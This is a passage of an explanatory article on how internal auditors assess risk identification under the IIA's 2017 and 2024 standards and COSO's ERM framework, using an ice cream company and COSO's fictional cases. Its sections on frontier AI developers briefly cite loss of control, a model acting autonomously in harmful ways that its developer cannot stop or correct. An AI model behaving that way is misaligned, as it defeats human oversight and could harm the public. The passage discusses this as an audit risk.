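# How internal auditors assess risk identification: the IIA standards, COSO's framework and frontier AI developers

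## Background: internal audit, risk registers and the two sets of guidance

Internal auditors examine how an organization works. They answer to its board and take no part in running what they examine. The profession's international association, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), defines internal audit as "an independent, objective assurance and advisory service" (*Glossary Comparison*, 2024). The auditors may be employees, an outside firm, or a mixture. Together they form the internal audit function, and a chief audit executive leads them and answers for their work.

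Internal auditors examine areas such as payroll, factory safety and data security. They also examine risk identification, the process by which an organization finds and describes what could affect its objectives. Auditors can check payroll payments against a list of employees, but they have no similar list for detecting the most important failure in risk identification, which is leaving a risk unrecorded.

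### Who the auditors are, and whom they answer to

Internal auditors do a different job from the external auditors who sign off a company's annual accounts, though outsiders often confuse the two. External auditors work for a separate firm and give shareholders and lenders an opinion on whether the financial statements present the company's position fairly. If a company has built its only factory on a flood plain, external auditors can still sign off its accounts as long as they are right, but an internal auditor should ask about the flood risk.

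A risk management department's work is closer to internal audit's. Its staff help managers identify risks, rate them and choose a response, and they usually keep the list of risks. But they work for management, so they can't easily give the board an independent assessment of that list.

The IIA describes this division of labor in its Three Lines Model, which it reissued on July 8, 2026 as one of its official *Statements of Position*. The first line is managers, who own the risks and run the controls. The second is specialists in risk, compliance and similar fields, who advise, monitor and challenge the managers. The third is internal audit, which gives the board independent assurance about everyone else's work. IIA-Australia (2026) places the first two lines inside the management hierarchy and internal audit outside it. The model began in 2013 as the "Three Lines of Defense", and the IIA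 later dropped "of Defense" after critics objected that a business succeeds by taking risks. One of those critics, Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, finds the 2026 wording better but so broad that a finance department or an information security team now fits both the first line and the second. He is right, but the overlap is between managers and their own specialists, and the revision keeps internal audit separate from both. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, also finds the core structure unchanged.

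Auditors report to the board because an auditor whose boss runs the activity under audit has a motive to judge it leniently. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) give the example of a chief audit executive who reports to the chief financial officer and has to audit the treasury, which reports to the same officer. Managers can also put pressure on auditors by answering requests for information slowly, restricting access to staff or premises, providing too small a budget for the job, or asking them to change a finding. Under the standards, the board therefore authorizes the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive and lets that person speak to it without senior managers present. The chief audit executive usually still reports to a manager on administrative matters, preferably the chief executive.

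The IIA's definition of "board" creates a weakness in this arrangement. In an organization without the usual kind of governing body, the term can refer to whoever governs at the top. That can be senior management, in which case the auditors report to the people they audit.

Internal auditors can share information with the risk department and remain independent. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), a newsletter for directors, recommends this, but cites a survey of nearly 2,000 professionals in which only 9 percent reported a mature arrangement for it. Auditors may also help with some risk management work, under safeguards, provided that managers still make the decisions, according to IIA Nederland's *The IIA publishes updated Statements of Position* (2026). Safeguards are needed because someone who helped write the list of risks is a poor judge of what is missing from it.

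### The vocabulary, at an ice cream company

Suppose a company makes ice cream. It has eighty employees, one factory, one cold store and a board of five. A small firm does its internal audits under contract. Its managers keep a risk register, a list of the risks they have identified, with an owner, ratings and a response for each. Part of it might look like this.

| Risk | Owner | Before controls | Response | After controls |
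|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold store fails and stock spoils | Operations manager | Frequent, costly | Temperature alarm, standby generator, service contract | Occasional, moderate |
| Bacteria in a batch make customers ill | Quality manager | Possible, ruinous | Pasteurization, tests on every batch, recall plan | Rare, ruinous |
| New flavors do not sell | Sales manager | Frequent, moderate | Trial runs in ten shops | Frequent, small |

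The ratings before controls describe inherent risk, the level that would exist if management did nothing, and the ratings after controls describe residual risk, the level that remains. Experience can inform the residual ratings, but the inherent ratings are always partly guesswork because the company has never run its cold store without an alarm. The difference between the two is how much managers believe their controls reduce the risk. Much ordinary audit work tests that belief, for example by checking whether the generator starts and whether anybody answers the alarm at three in the morning.

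The board separately decides how much risk the company should carry. The IIA glossary defines risk appetite as the types and amount of risk that an organization is willing to accept in pursuit of its strategies and objectives. The 2017 definition referred only to a "level" of risk. Adding types suits a company like this one, whose board may be willing to let half of its new flavors fail but accept almost no chance of making a customer ill.

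Risk tolerance is narrower than risk appetite. It is the variation in performance that an organization will accept for a particular objective. If the company aims to deliver 98 percent of orders on time, the board might accept a rate as low as 95 percent. A company can stay within every tolerance and still exceed its risk appetite. For example, its deliveries may arrive on time and its freezers hold their temperature while half of its sales have come to depend on one supermarket chain, which the board never agreed to.

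Auditors give the board assurance, which the IIA defines as a statement meant to raise confidence in a process when someone compares it with established criteria. For example, an auditor who has seen the records gives modest assurance by reporting that company policy tells all six department heads to review the risk register every quarter, and that all six did so in each of the last four quarters. Saying only that the register looks fine would be an opinion. The policy provides the evaluation criteria, the desired state against which the auditor compares the facts, and any gap between the two is a finding. Assurance may be limited or reasonable, depending on how much the auditors checked, but neither is a guarantee.

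Auditors used many of these terms before the IIA standards defined them. The 2017 glossary had no entries for assurance, inherent risk, residual risk, risk tolerance or criteria.

Suppose that only one technician in the region can repair the cold store's compressor, and that she retires in the spring. The register has no entry for this risk. The alarm passes its test, the generator starts, the quarterly reviews take place, and the auditors have nothing to report. The company may still lose its summer stock if the compressor fails after she retires. The central problem in auditing risk identification is whether any evaluation criteria can detect such an omission.

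### The IIA, COSO and the force of their texts

The IIA was founded in 1941 and has more than 265,000 members. It issued its present standards, the *Complete Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), on January 9, 2024, and they took effect a year later. They contain requirements and advice under 15 principles and apply to anyone who provides internal audit services, whether employee or contractor. The word "must" marks an unconditional requirement and "should" a preferred practice. Auditors who cannot meet a requirement have to achieve its purpose another way, and the chief audit executive has to document the reason.

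The IIA's standards are binding in the way a professional code is, but they are not law, and the IIA acknowledges that not every organization needs internal audit. Legal force comes from a statute or regulator that requires a company to maintain an internal audit function or specifies that function's powers.

The other body, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), dates from 1985, when five professional associations joined to sponsor a private inquiry into the causes of fraudulent financial reporting, chaired by James Treadway. After the inquiry ended, the committee went on to publish frameworks on internal control, risk management and fraud. COSO (2026) describes itself as a voluntary private-sector organization, and its sponsors are still the American Accounting Association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, Financial Executives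 International, the Institute of Management Accountants and the IIA.

The IIA is one of COSO's five sponsors. Agreement between the two bodies is weaker evidence than it looks, because the internal audit profession contributed to both texts.

### COSO's two frameworks

COSO has two main frameworks, which people often confuse. *Internal Control—Integrated Framework*, in its 2013 edition, covers controls over operations, reporting and legal compliance. RSM's *COSO issues guidance on GenAI, governance and decision confidence* (2026) reports that COSO has recently applied the framework's 17 principles to generative AI. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of companies listed in the United States to report on their controls over financial reporting. The securities regulator requires them to use a recognized framework for this, and they usually choose COSO's.

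COSO's other framework, *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), is the one that bears on risk identification. Enterprise risk management means managing risk across a whole organization, instead of department by department, and as part of choosing its strategy. The accounting firm PwC wrote the text under the direction of COSO's board, and it builds on a version from 2004, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Updated COSO ERM framework ties in risk with strategy* (2017). Organizations have no comparable legal duty to use it. IAS Plus' *COSO's Updated ERM Framework* lists it as open to voluntary adoption from September 6, 2017.

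COSO says that the two frameworks are distinct and that neither supersedes the other. At the ice cream company, managers would use the internal control framework to ask whether somebody checks the temperature log and whether a second person approves large payments. They would use the enterprise risk management framework to ask whether to sell half their output to one supermarket chain. COSO holds that risks of this second kind, which come from the strategy itself or from its poor fit with the organization's mission, destroy the most value. The executive summary gives no data to support that ranking, though it is plausible.

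The 2017 framework has five components and 20 principles. Governance and culture (five principles) covers the board's oversight and the behavior an organization expects of its staff. In strategy and objective-setting (four), the organization sets its risk appetite and evaluates alternative strategies. In performance (five), the core of the process, people identify risks, assess their severity, prioritize them, respond to them and combine them into an overall view. Review and revision (three) covers substantial changes and whether the process still works. Information, communication and reporting (three) covers getting what people know about risk to those who need it.

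An auditor interested in risk identification has to consider several of these components together. COSO places identifying risks under performance, setting the appetite against which the board judges them under strategy, and noticing changes in the world largely under review. It also warns that enterprise risk management is more than a "risk listing", so a tidy register does not by itself show that anyone is managing risk.

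Practice seems to lag well behind the guidance. Lamb (2026), in *COSO Releases Board Governance and ERM Guidance*, reports on a global survey of risk professionals for COSO in which more than half said their organizations still treat enterprise risk management mainly as a compliance or assurance exercise. Only 7 percent called it fully integrated into strategic decisions. Risk professionals could be expected to want it to play a more strategic role, and 98 percent did. The 7 percent figure is more telling, since they had little reason to understate their own influence.

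### Catastrophic AI risks and the missing loss history

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have ordinary business risks, but they also name some that most companies do not have. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual grouping of these risks, which it takes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers founded. A model might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might carry out or assist cyberattacks well beyond what the attackers could otherwise manage. Or it might act autonomously in harmful ways that its developer cannot stop or correct, which people in the field call loss of control.

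Some of these dangers can arise before a model is released. Thieves could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or it could do harm while running inside the company. Gomez and colleagues add that organizational failings such as weak access controls and poor oversight make catastrophe more likely. Internal auditors are familiar with such failings. Gomez and colleagues also report that recent models had crossed thresholds for weapons-related capability, which had triggered stronger protections under the developers' own safety frameworks.

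For an auditor, these risks differ from others because they have no loss history, which is a record of past losses used to estimate how often a loss happens and how much it costs. The ice cream company has a loss history for its cold store. If the store broke down four times in twenty years and each breakdown cost $50,000 on average, the expected loss is about $10,000 a year, and an auditor can compare the rating in the register with that figure. The company has never poisoned a customer, but other food companies have, so its managers can use records from insurers and food safety agencies. A frontier AI developer has no such records to use, because no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kinds on the list.

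A clean record is weak evidence of safety when the event is rare. A company with a one-in-twenty chance of disaster each year has about a 60 percent chance of getting through ten years without one, and during those years its staff would see much the same thing as staff at a company whose chance is one in a thousand. For AI developers, a clean record also becomes outdated quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used in training grows four- to fivefold a year and that major releases come roughly every 110 days, so months without an incident on one model are weak evidence about the next.

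The ratings in such a company's register must therefore rest on tests of what a model can do, expert judgment and analogies with other industries, rather than on past losses. An auditor can examine how people arrived at a rating but has no record of outcomes to compare it with. The IIA also defines risk by its effect on an organization's objectives. That works tolerably well at the ice cream company, since a poisoned batch would ruin the company as well as its customers' health. But the damage from an engineered pathogen would fall almost entirely on people outside the developer, and it could exceed anything the developer owns or could insure. If the developer's objectives don't mention those people, its managers can rate the risk by the loss to the developer alone, and the rating will be far too low.

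## What the IIA standards require of auditors

The ice cream company's risk register has no entry for the technician who retires in the spring. Until January 2025, the IIA's standards required the company's auditors to judge whether managers were identifying their significant risks. The current edition has no requirement worded that way. Whether auditors still have this duty depends on how several other requirements fit together and on which parts of the text are mandatory.

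### Which parts of the text bind auditors

Each of the 2024 standards opens with its requirements, the only part that binds auditors. It then gives considerations for implementation, which use "should" and "may", followed by examples of evidence an auditor could keep to demonstrate conformance. The IIA regards all the requirements as necessary to achieve its principles (*IPPF Evolution FAQ*, 2023).

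The difference between a requirement and a consideration matters when an outside assessor examines whether an internal audit function conforms to the standards, which must happen at least once every five years. The chief audit executive has to account for any departure from a requirement, but can ignore a consideration and still pass.

In the 2017 edition, "should" meant that the IIA expected auditors to comply unless, in their professional judgment, circumstances justified a departure. Now it marks only a preference. The 2017 edition also had "interpretations", explanatory paragraphs that were part of the mandatory text. These are no longer a separate element, according to the IIA's *Two-way Mapping* (2024), a table that matches each passage of the 2017 edition with its most similar counterpart in the new one.

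### The 2017 duty to evaluate risk management

Standard 2120 of the 2017 edition required auditors to "evaluate the effectiveness and contribute to the improvement of risk management processes". Under the standard's interpretation, they had to judge effectiveness by assessing whether the organization's objectives fitted its mission, whether "significant risks are identified and assessed", whether the responses suited the risk appetite, and whether information about risk reached staff, managers and the board in time for them to do their jobs.

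The phrase about significant risks covers all of them, whether or not anybody has recorded them, so auditors had to test for completeness. Managers at the ice cream company could not pass that test merely by reviewing the register every quarter. An auditor who learned of the technician's retirement would have had evidence against the process, even if every review had been on time.

The IIA's *Implementation Guide Standard 2120* suggested that auditors read the strategy, the board's minutes and recent risk assessments, interview staff at several levels and follow developments in the industry. It said that auditors would typically make their own risk assessment and could then perform a gap analysis, comparing the risks that managers had identified with those they should have identified. The guide also advised auditors to alert managers to new risks. It listed "false assurance", which means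 telling the board that a process works when it does not, among the internal audit function's own risks.

This duty was less demanding in practice than the first sentence of Standard 2120 suggests. The standard set no deadline, let auditors collect their evidence over many engagements, and did not itself require a written opinion for the board. The gap analysis was optional. Under the guide, auditors could show conformance with documents such as the internal audit charter, the audit plan and minutes of meetings at which their recommendations came up. An internal audit function could probably have satisfied an assessor without ever looking hard for a missing risk.

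### What the 2024 edition has instead

The IIA maps the opening sentence of Standard 2120 to Standards 9.1 and 14.4. Under Standard 9.1, the chief audit executive must understand the organization's governance, risk management and control processes in order to develop an audit strategy and plan. Under Standard 14.4, auditors must decide whether to recommend improvements, ask managers for an action plan or agree on one with them. The IIA also maps the judgment about significant risks to Standard 9.1, under which the chief audit executive "must consider how the organization identifies and assesses significant risks".

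| 2017 edition | Closest 2024 text, by the IIA's mapping | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors must evaluate risk management and help improve it (2120) | The chief audit executive must understand it (9.1); auditors must decide how to pursue improvements (14.4) | Understanding replaces evaluation |
| Auditors judge whether the organization identifies significant risks (2120, interpretation) | The chief audit executive must consider how it does so (9.1) | No verdict is necessary |
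| Auditors judge whether objectives fit the mission (2120, interpretation) | None | The IIA deleted it |
| Auditors must evaluate the potential for fraud and how the organization manages it (2120.A2) | The audit plan must consider coverage of fraud risk (9.4) | Evaluation becomes a matter for planning |
| Sound procedures do not guarantee finding every significant risk (1220.A3) | Auditors need not be infallible (Principle 4) | A general disclaimer replaces a specific one |

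An auditor can understand a process without judging it. The ice cream company's auditors could accurately write that six department heads review the register each quarter and that nobody else contributes. That would largely satisfy Standard 9.1, even if they never added that such a process tends to miss risks that fall between departments. The IIA's examples of evidence fit this reading. They include notes of discussions, minutes that the chief audit executive has reviewed and a record of the organization's risk appetite, none of which is a conclusion about whether the process works.

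The considerations under Standard 9.1 come closer to evaluation. They advise the chief audit executive to gather information on the "maturity" of risk management, including whether the organization has defined its risk appetite and adopted a strategy or framework. But a company can do both and still fail to identify some of its risks.

The risk areas that auditors must cover have also changed. Rule 2120.A1 of the 2017 edition required auditors to evaluate the organization's exposure to risk in five areas, starting with the achievement of its strategic objectives. Standard 9.1 now names four "key risk areas", which are reliable information, effective and efficient operations, the safeguarding of assets, and compliance with the law. Strategy has moved to governance, where the chief audit executive must consider how the organization sets its strategic objectives. This change fits poorly with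 COSO's view that the most damaging risks come from strategy, although the yearly assessment on which the audit plan is based must still cover strategies, objectives and risks together.

### Whether the change weakened the duty

The IIA does not present any of this as a reduction. Its mapping marks only one part of Standard 2120 as deleted, the check that objectives fit the mission. When the IIA announced the new standards, it still described internal auditors as evaluating and improving the effectiveness of risk management, and the definition of internal auditing, now in the glossary, uses the same words.

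The definition is weaker support than it looks, because it contains no "must" and comes from a different body. According to the IIA's *Report on the Standard-setting and Public Comment Processes* (2024), the institute's global board of directors keeps control of the definition, while a separate standards board develops the requirements. The definition's survival is therefore weak evidence of what the drafters intended for Standard 2120.

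Standard 9.4 is a better argument because it is a requirement. The audit plan must "specify internal audit services that support the evaluation and improvement" of governance, risk management and control. *Standards Update*, an unsigned teaching document that also compares the two editions, traces Standard 2120 to Standards 9.1 and 9.4. That is a better match for the duty to evaluate than the IIA's own pairing with Standard 14.4. The board must approve the plan, and the chief audit executive must tell the board why any high-risk area or activity has no assurance engagement. A chief audit executive who rates the company's risk identification as a high-risk activity therefore cannot leave it out without telling the board why.

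A plan can meet Standard 9.4 without anyone examining how the company as a whole finds its risks. For example, audits of payroll, hygiene and purchasing support the evaluation of risk management only in those three areas. Some of the planned services may be advisory, such as a risk workshop for managers, and auditors need not judge effectiveness in advisory work.

Standard 14.5 requires auditors to end every assurance engagement with a conclusion that states their judgment on the effectiveness of the governance, risk management "and/or" control processes of the activity they reviewed. If they find no gap between the criteria and the facts, Standard 14.2 requires them to provide assurance that those processes are effective. This comes close to restoring the former Standard 2120 when the activity is the company's risk identification, but when it is the cold store, the auditors can limit their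 conclusion to the alarm and the generator.

The rules on due professional care are slightly firmer on risk management than they were in 2017. Auditors then had to consider its adequacy and effectiveness, and under Standard 4.2 they now have to assess them. But these rules govern how carefully auditors plan and perform a service, and do not require a separate evaluation of risk management.

The drafters treated governance and control in much the same way as risk management. The 2017 edition required auditors to assess governance and evaluate controls, and the IIA now matches both duties mainly with Standard 9.1. Auditors probably still have to test controls, because the drafters seem to have moved evaluation from the general description of the job into individual engagements and kept Standard 9.1 as preparation for them. *Standards Update* supports this reading, since it describes the understanding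 that Standard 9.1 requires as a prerequisite for building the audit strategy.

The arrangement works for controls because a generator or a payment approval is part of some activity that an engagement can cover. Risk identification happens across the whole organization, so auditors will evaluate it as a whole only if somebody puts it in the audit plan as a separate subject.

As written, the duty is weaker in the 2024 edition than in the 2017 edition. An internal audit function that never judged whether its organization identified significant risks did not conform to the 2017 edition. It can conform to the 2024 edition if its plan includes other services that support the evaluation of risk management and no law, regulator or board requires more.

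A board can easily ask for more by writing the evaluation into the internal audit function's mandate or insisting on it when it approves the plan. It can also request a conclusion about the whole organization. Standard 11.3 requires the chief audit executive to base such a conclusion on several engagements and to state the criteria, the scope and the supporting information.

Commentators have mostly emphasized what the new edition adds. Fornelius and Gallinger (2025), in *The Impact of the New Global Internal Audit Standards*, call it modernized and comprehensive, and note that it emphasizes performance and continuous improvement as well as conformance. Grant Thornton (2024) finds its guidance clearer and more direct. Optro's *Top Headlines That Defined the Year for Internal Audit* (2024) credits it with setting higher expectations for quality assessments, strategic planning, collaboration,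 communication with boards and managers, and performance measurement, but does not list the evaluation of risk management among these improvements.

The issue also drew little attention in the public consultation. The IIA received 1,612 survey responses to its draft, with nearly 19,000 specific comments. Its report on the process groups the main comments into 12 themes, such as excessive prescription, unclear rules for external assessments and the rating of findings. None of the 12 concerns the duty to evaluate risk management. Perhaps most auditors assumed that the definition already covered it. The draft also rebuilt the whole structure of the standards, which gave them more obvious things to argue about. Mike Peppers, who then chaired the standards board, said in Internal Auditor's *Setting the Standards* (2023) that auditors needed "clear and direct guidance", but the 2017 edition was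 clearer about the duty to evaluate risk management than the edition that replaced it.

### When auditors may rely on managers' information

Auditors still have to form their own view of the organization's risks. Standard 9.4 requires the chief audit executive to base the audit plan on a documented assessment of strategies, objectives and risks, and to repeat the assessment at least once a year. The 2017 edition had a similar rule. The assessment must draw on input from the board and senior managers, so it can miss the same risks they do.

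According to the considerations under Standard 9.4, auditors "should independently review and validate the key risks" that managers have identified through the organization's risk management system. They should also rely on managers' information about risk only if they have concluded that the organization's risk management processes are effective.

Read literally, validation applies only to risks that managers have already identified. At the ice cream company, an auditor could confirm that spoiled stock, bacteria and unpopular flavors are real and important risks without considering the technician. But the IIA says the purpose of validation is to make sure that the auditors' own assessment covers the organization's key risks. Checking three entries in the register cannot ensure that, so the auditor would also have to look for risks without starting from the register, for instance by listing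 the people and machines each product depends on and asking what happens if one of them is missing.

The advice on reliance is more demanding and restores much of what Standard 2120 required. An auditor who wants to plan next year's work from the risk register first has to evaluate the process that produced it. If department heads never speak to the maintenance staff, the auditor should not rely on the register.

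This is still advice, and it conflicts with other advice under the same standard. If the internal audit function lacks the resources to assess every risk each year, the IIA accepts that the chief audit executive may need to rely more on sources such as managers' risk assessments. Small functions are the most likely to be in that position and also the least able to evaluate managers' processes first, and the standard does not resolve this conflict.

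Some practitioners would rely on managers more readily. A column in CMSWire, objecting to IIA guidance on fraud, argues that managers should assess the risk of fraud, that auditors should obtain assurance that the assessment is adequate, and that the chief audit executive should rely on it if it is. Standard 9.4 also makes reliance depend on a favorable judgment of managers' work, but the two differ on how much checking should continue after that judgment. For finding omissions, some duplication is worth the extra work, because a second list made by different people is one of the few things that can expose a gap in the first.

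Standard 9.5 covers reliance on other assurance providers, and the IIA counts the risk management department among them. The chief audit executive must coordinate with these providers and consider relying on their work. The 2017 standards used "should" instead of "must". An internal audit function that relies on their work must document its basis for doing so and remains responsible for its own conclusions. The considerations advise the chief audit executive to look at the provider's reporting lines, conflicts of interest, qualifications and methods, and at whether sufficient evidence supports its findings.

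Two tools the IIA suggests for coordination do little to make the list of risks more complete. An assurance map is a matrix of the organization's risks and the providers who cover each one. It can show that nobody checks the ice cream company's recall plan, but it would miss the technician's retirement because it includes only risks that somebody has already named. A shared risk register saves work and gives everyone the same vocabulary, but it can also mean that auditors no longer write a separate list. Auditors who want to use one would do better to write their own list first and merge the two afterward.

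### What remains of the warning in Standard 1220.A3

The 2017 edition acknowledged the limits of audit work in two places. Standard 1220 stated that due professional care does not imply infallibility. Standard 1220.A3 added that assurance procedures alone, even when auditors perform them with due care, "do not guarantee that all significant risks will be identified". In the IIA's mapping, both correspond to a single passage under Principle 4 of the 2024 edition, which says that auditors "are not expected to be infallible".

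The general disclaimer that auditors are not infallible covers mistakes such as misreading a document or skipping a test. Standard 1220.A3 warned of a limit in the procedures themselves, since an auditor could do everything properly and still miss a significant risk. A director who has only the general disclaimer may reasonably suppose that a better auditor would have found everything. The specific warning is more useful in a report on risk identification, and nothing in the 2024 edition stops auditors from including it.

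Standard 1220.A3 also required auditors to be alert to significant risks that might affect objectives, operations or resources. The IIA matches this duty with parts of Standard 4.2 and with the rules for planning an engagement. The closest wording is in an item of Standard 4.2 that the IIA maps to something else, which requires auditors to assess the probability of errors, fraud, noncompliance and "other risks that might affect objectives, operations, or resources". Assessing a probability is, if anything, more demanding than being alert. But again, the rule applies to the services that auditors are already planning or performing.

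Standard 4.2 also bears on harm to people outside the organization. It requires auditors to assess the interests of stakeholders other than those they work for, and the IIA's glossary includes the public among possible stakeholders. The considerations mention safety, and exposure to risks "that may not be obviously related to the organization's strategy and objectives". An auditor at a frontier AI developer could cite this passage when asking about harm to outsiders, even if the company's stated objectives don't mention them. This would not settle the argument, because the standard does not specify how much weight those interests should have.

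### The Topical Requirements in force in late 2026

The IIA also issues Topical Requirements, which set a mandatory baseline for auditing particular subjects. They take effect 12 months after the IIA issues them, and quality assessors then check whether auditors conform, according to the IIA's *What are Topical Requirements?*. They apply to assurance engagements whose scope includes the subject, but UHY (2026) notes that they are only a recommendation for advisory work. Benito Ybarra, an executive vice president of the IIA, told Cybersecurity Asia that they "do not mandate internal audit functions to examine a specific topic".

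Two of the IIA's Topical Requirements are in force in early December 2026. The one on cybersecurity took effect on February 5, 2026, and the one on third parties on September 15, 2026, according to a white paper by the Professional Services Firms Group (2026). A requirement on organizational behavior follows on December 15, 2026, and one on organizational resilience on April 30, 2027. None of the four is about risk identification or artificial intelligence.

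The Topical Requirements do bear on risk identification within their own fields. *Embedding the IIA Topical Requirement on cyber security* (Durrant and Wright, 2026) describes them as a minimum baseline for assessing specific high-risk areas. The IIA says the cybersecurity requirement covers the design and implementation of governance, risk management and control processes. The IIA's glossary defines risk management as a process to "identify, assess, manage, and control" potential events. An auditor who assesses how a company manages cybersecurity risk therefore has to ask how the company identifies it. In this one field, the IIA has a mandatory rule fairly close to the old Standard 2120. At a frontier AI developer, the rule would apply to an audit of the company's defenses against model theft.

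If the ice cream company's technician works for the outside firm that services the cold store, the requirement on third parties would apply to an audit of that firm's contract. An auditor who asked how the firm would replace her might learn that it could not. But the audit plan would first have to include the contract.

The organizational behavior requirement covers people's observable actions, decisions and dealings with one another, according to Accounting Today's *IIA issues requirements for organizational behavior*. This matters to risk identification because a risk register depends on staff who are willing to report bad news. The resilience requirement is more directly related, since an auditor who examines how a company would survive a disruption has to ask which disruptions its managers have considered. The IIA's *Organizational Resilience Topical Requirement* (2026) gives auditors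 a consistent basis for evaluating governance, risk management and control in this area, but they are not required to apply it before April 30, 2027.

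## What COSO counts as good risk identification

The IIA's standards require auditors to use evaluation criteria but supply none for risk identification, so the obvious place to look is COSO's 2017 framework. Almost any company that keeps a risk register could claim to meet the framework's Principle 10, "Identifies Risk", which reads "The organization identifies risk that impacts the performance of strategy and business objectives."

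COSO sells the full framework, but it has also published a compendium of nine cases that show the principles in use (COSO, 2018). PwC developed the cases, which are about fictional organizations, from interviews, case studies and research. COSO warns that they are neither instructions nor best practice, but they give an auditor a fair idea of what COSO would accept. The auditor can turn them into criteria, ideally agreed with managers before the work begins.

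### Starting from objectives

Principle 10 ties every risk to an objective. In one of COSO's cases, Friendly Fruit Juice Company is launching a line of plant-based juices and wants it to make up 20 percent of sales by the end of the first year. Four departments (procurement, manufacturing, distribution and marketing) write down what each must achieve to reach that target, and then the risks to each objective. When the managers merge the four lists, they realize that the combined table no longer shows which objectives are in danger. They go back through the seven objectives and ask whether the company can still expect to meet each one.

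Setting risks beside objectives showed, as a plain list would not have, that marketing and distribution had recorded much the same risk but rated it differently. It also showed that ingredient prices affected objectives in more than one department, so a problem that looked modest to the buyers could threaten the whole launch.

For each objective, a risk inventory built this way lists the target, the risks to the objective, their likelihood and impact, and the company's response. A university in another case also records the assumptions behind its objectives, such as growing enrollment and the level of government funding. These assumptions are probably the most useful part for an auditor, because if enrollment stops growing, the plan is at risk even if every department has reported its own risks correctly.

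The arrangement also gives auditors a simple way to look for gaps. If an objective has no risks listed beside it, either it is very safe or nobody has examined it. But this check misses objectives whose lists are incomplete. At the ice cream company, on-time delivery would already have "Cold store fails and stock spoils" beside it, so an auditor could easily move on without hearing about the technician who retires in the spring.

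Auditors also have to decide what a complete inventory would be, because risks can't be counted like the employees on a payroll. In *Rethink your attitude to risk*, Leitch (2004), an accountant and former auditor, points out that risks have no obvious boundaries and that there are infinitely many of them, although guides treat them like buses, as separate objects that arrive in small numbers. Each entry in a register therefore stands for a set of possible events. For example, "Cold store fails" covers a power cut, a burst pipe and a broken compressor that nobody can repair.

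So the operations manager could fairly say that the technician's retirement is already in the register, but the response beside the entry does not deal with it. The alarm and the generator do not help with a broken compressor, and the service contract may depend on the same technician. An auditor should ask whether the entries together cover the main ways an objective could fail, and whether any entry is so broad that its response covers only part of it.

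### Wording an entry

Most of the risks in COSO's cases are written in the form "The possibility of [event] and the impact on [objective]." The juice company, for example, records the possibility that current vendors will not take the new product, and the impact on inventory. This form keeps people from writing only "competition" and leaving readers to guess what might happen and which objective it would affect.

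It has no place for the cause, however, which weakens some of COSO's own examples. A technology company in the compendium lists the possibility of a delayed launch and the impact on being first to market. Those are nearly the same thing, so the entry is nearly circular. Customers' preferences had changed, and the company might have to redesign a feature. Managers could have acted on that cause, but the entry omits it.

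A usable entry needs a cause, an event and an effect. Suppose the ice cream company's operations manager hears about the technician and adds this to the register:

> Inadequate maintenance cover.

This is a cause with nothing after it. One manager who has to rate it may picture a dirty filter and another a warehouse of melted stock, and their ratings will differ because they are rating different things. A better version would be:

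> Only one technician in the region can repair the cold store's compressor, and she retires in the spring. If the compressor breaks down in summer, there may be nobody to repair it before the stock melts, and the company would miss its objective of delivering 98 percent of orders on time.

Managers can now see where to act. They can pay the technician to train a successor, which deals with the cause. A second compressor would make the event less likely, and a reservation in another firm's cold store would limit the effect. An auditor can also test the new wording, which wasn't possible with "inadequate", by checking the retirement date and calling other repair firms.

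Giving only the effect of a risk is just as common a mistake. The entry "New flavors do not sell" in the company's register only restates a sales objective in the negative. The cause could be price, taste, a cold summer or a supermarket putting the tubs on the bottom shelf, and each would call for a different response.

### How managers find risks, and the case of Gulf Technology

Managers in the compendium's cases identify risks through surveys, interviews and workshops, among other methods, though the compendium has no single list of approved methods. At the juice company, the distribution team analyzes its process step by step, the manufacturing team models the flow of product from purchase to finished juice, and the marketers use public data and focus groups.

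COSO's most detailed case on Principle 10 is Gulf Technology, a fictional American-style listed company that sells services, software and hardware. It used to identify risks once a year, through surveys, interviews and workshops, but found this too slow for an industry in which products and tastes change quickly. It kept the annual exercise and gave each new product a working group that met weekly, in which anybody could raise a risk without fear of retribution. The groups also used software to search customers' blogs, forum posts and recorded visits to the company's website for signs of trouble.

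During the development of one product, the product manager realized from the software's results that customers' preferences had changed and the design would disappoint them. Her group identified two risks, a late launch and unhappy customers, and saw that reducing one would increase the other. They chose to change the design and accept a possible delay.

A month before the launch date, the developers asked for at least three more weeks to test a component. A competitor was about to release a similar product. The manager removed the component and launched on time, rather than launch with it untested, replace it with an older one, or delay. Three months later, sales were lagging and customers were complaining about the missing feature. The group's review concluded that customers would have accepted a delay of two to three weeks, but not one of more than a month.

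COSO presents this as a story about learning from experience. It is a good one, but a weaker example of risk identification. The group identified both risks early and discussed them every week, but it lacked evidence on how long customers would wait, and the launch decision depended on that. An auditor reading the minutes before the launch could have asked what the manager based her belief on that a short delay would be so costly. The same software might even have shown how long customers would wait.

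COSO made up the company in this case, so the case is not evidence that searching forums finds more risks than a workshop. Searching forums is also a poor way to find new technology's dangers that nobody has met yet, because people write there about products they have used and problems they have had.

Better questions may be as valuable as more data. *From Guidance to Action* (Luttenton, Samp and Stone, 2026), which COSO commissioned from consultants at the accounting firm Crowe, describes how a chief risk officer's staff at a brokerage stopped asking managers "What keeps you up at night?" Instead, they learned the business first and arrived with views of their own. The head of risk at a transport company asked the board's audit committee for its own risk assessment and kept it separate from management's. The differences between the two led to fuller discussions.

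The most useful question in the paper is "what has to go right?", which a survey respondent suggested. At the ice cream company, the cold store has to keep working all summer, so somebody has to be able to repair the compressor, and only one technician can. Asking the question leads from the objective to the technician in about a minute, even if nobody had thought of her as a risk before.

Luttenton and colleagues also argue that people usually know about the most damaging risks but don't mention them. Only 20 percent of their survey respondents reported high psychological safety in leadership discussions, meaning that people feel able to raise doubts without being punished. They give no evidence that the most damaging risks are usually known. That assumption fits the ice cream company well, since the technician knows when she is retiring, but it is less safe for a company whose products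 can do things that nobody has tested for.

### When the strategy itself is wrong

A company can look diligently for risks to its plans without asking whether the plans are sound. Three principles that come before Principle 10 in COSO's framework are meant to prevent this.

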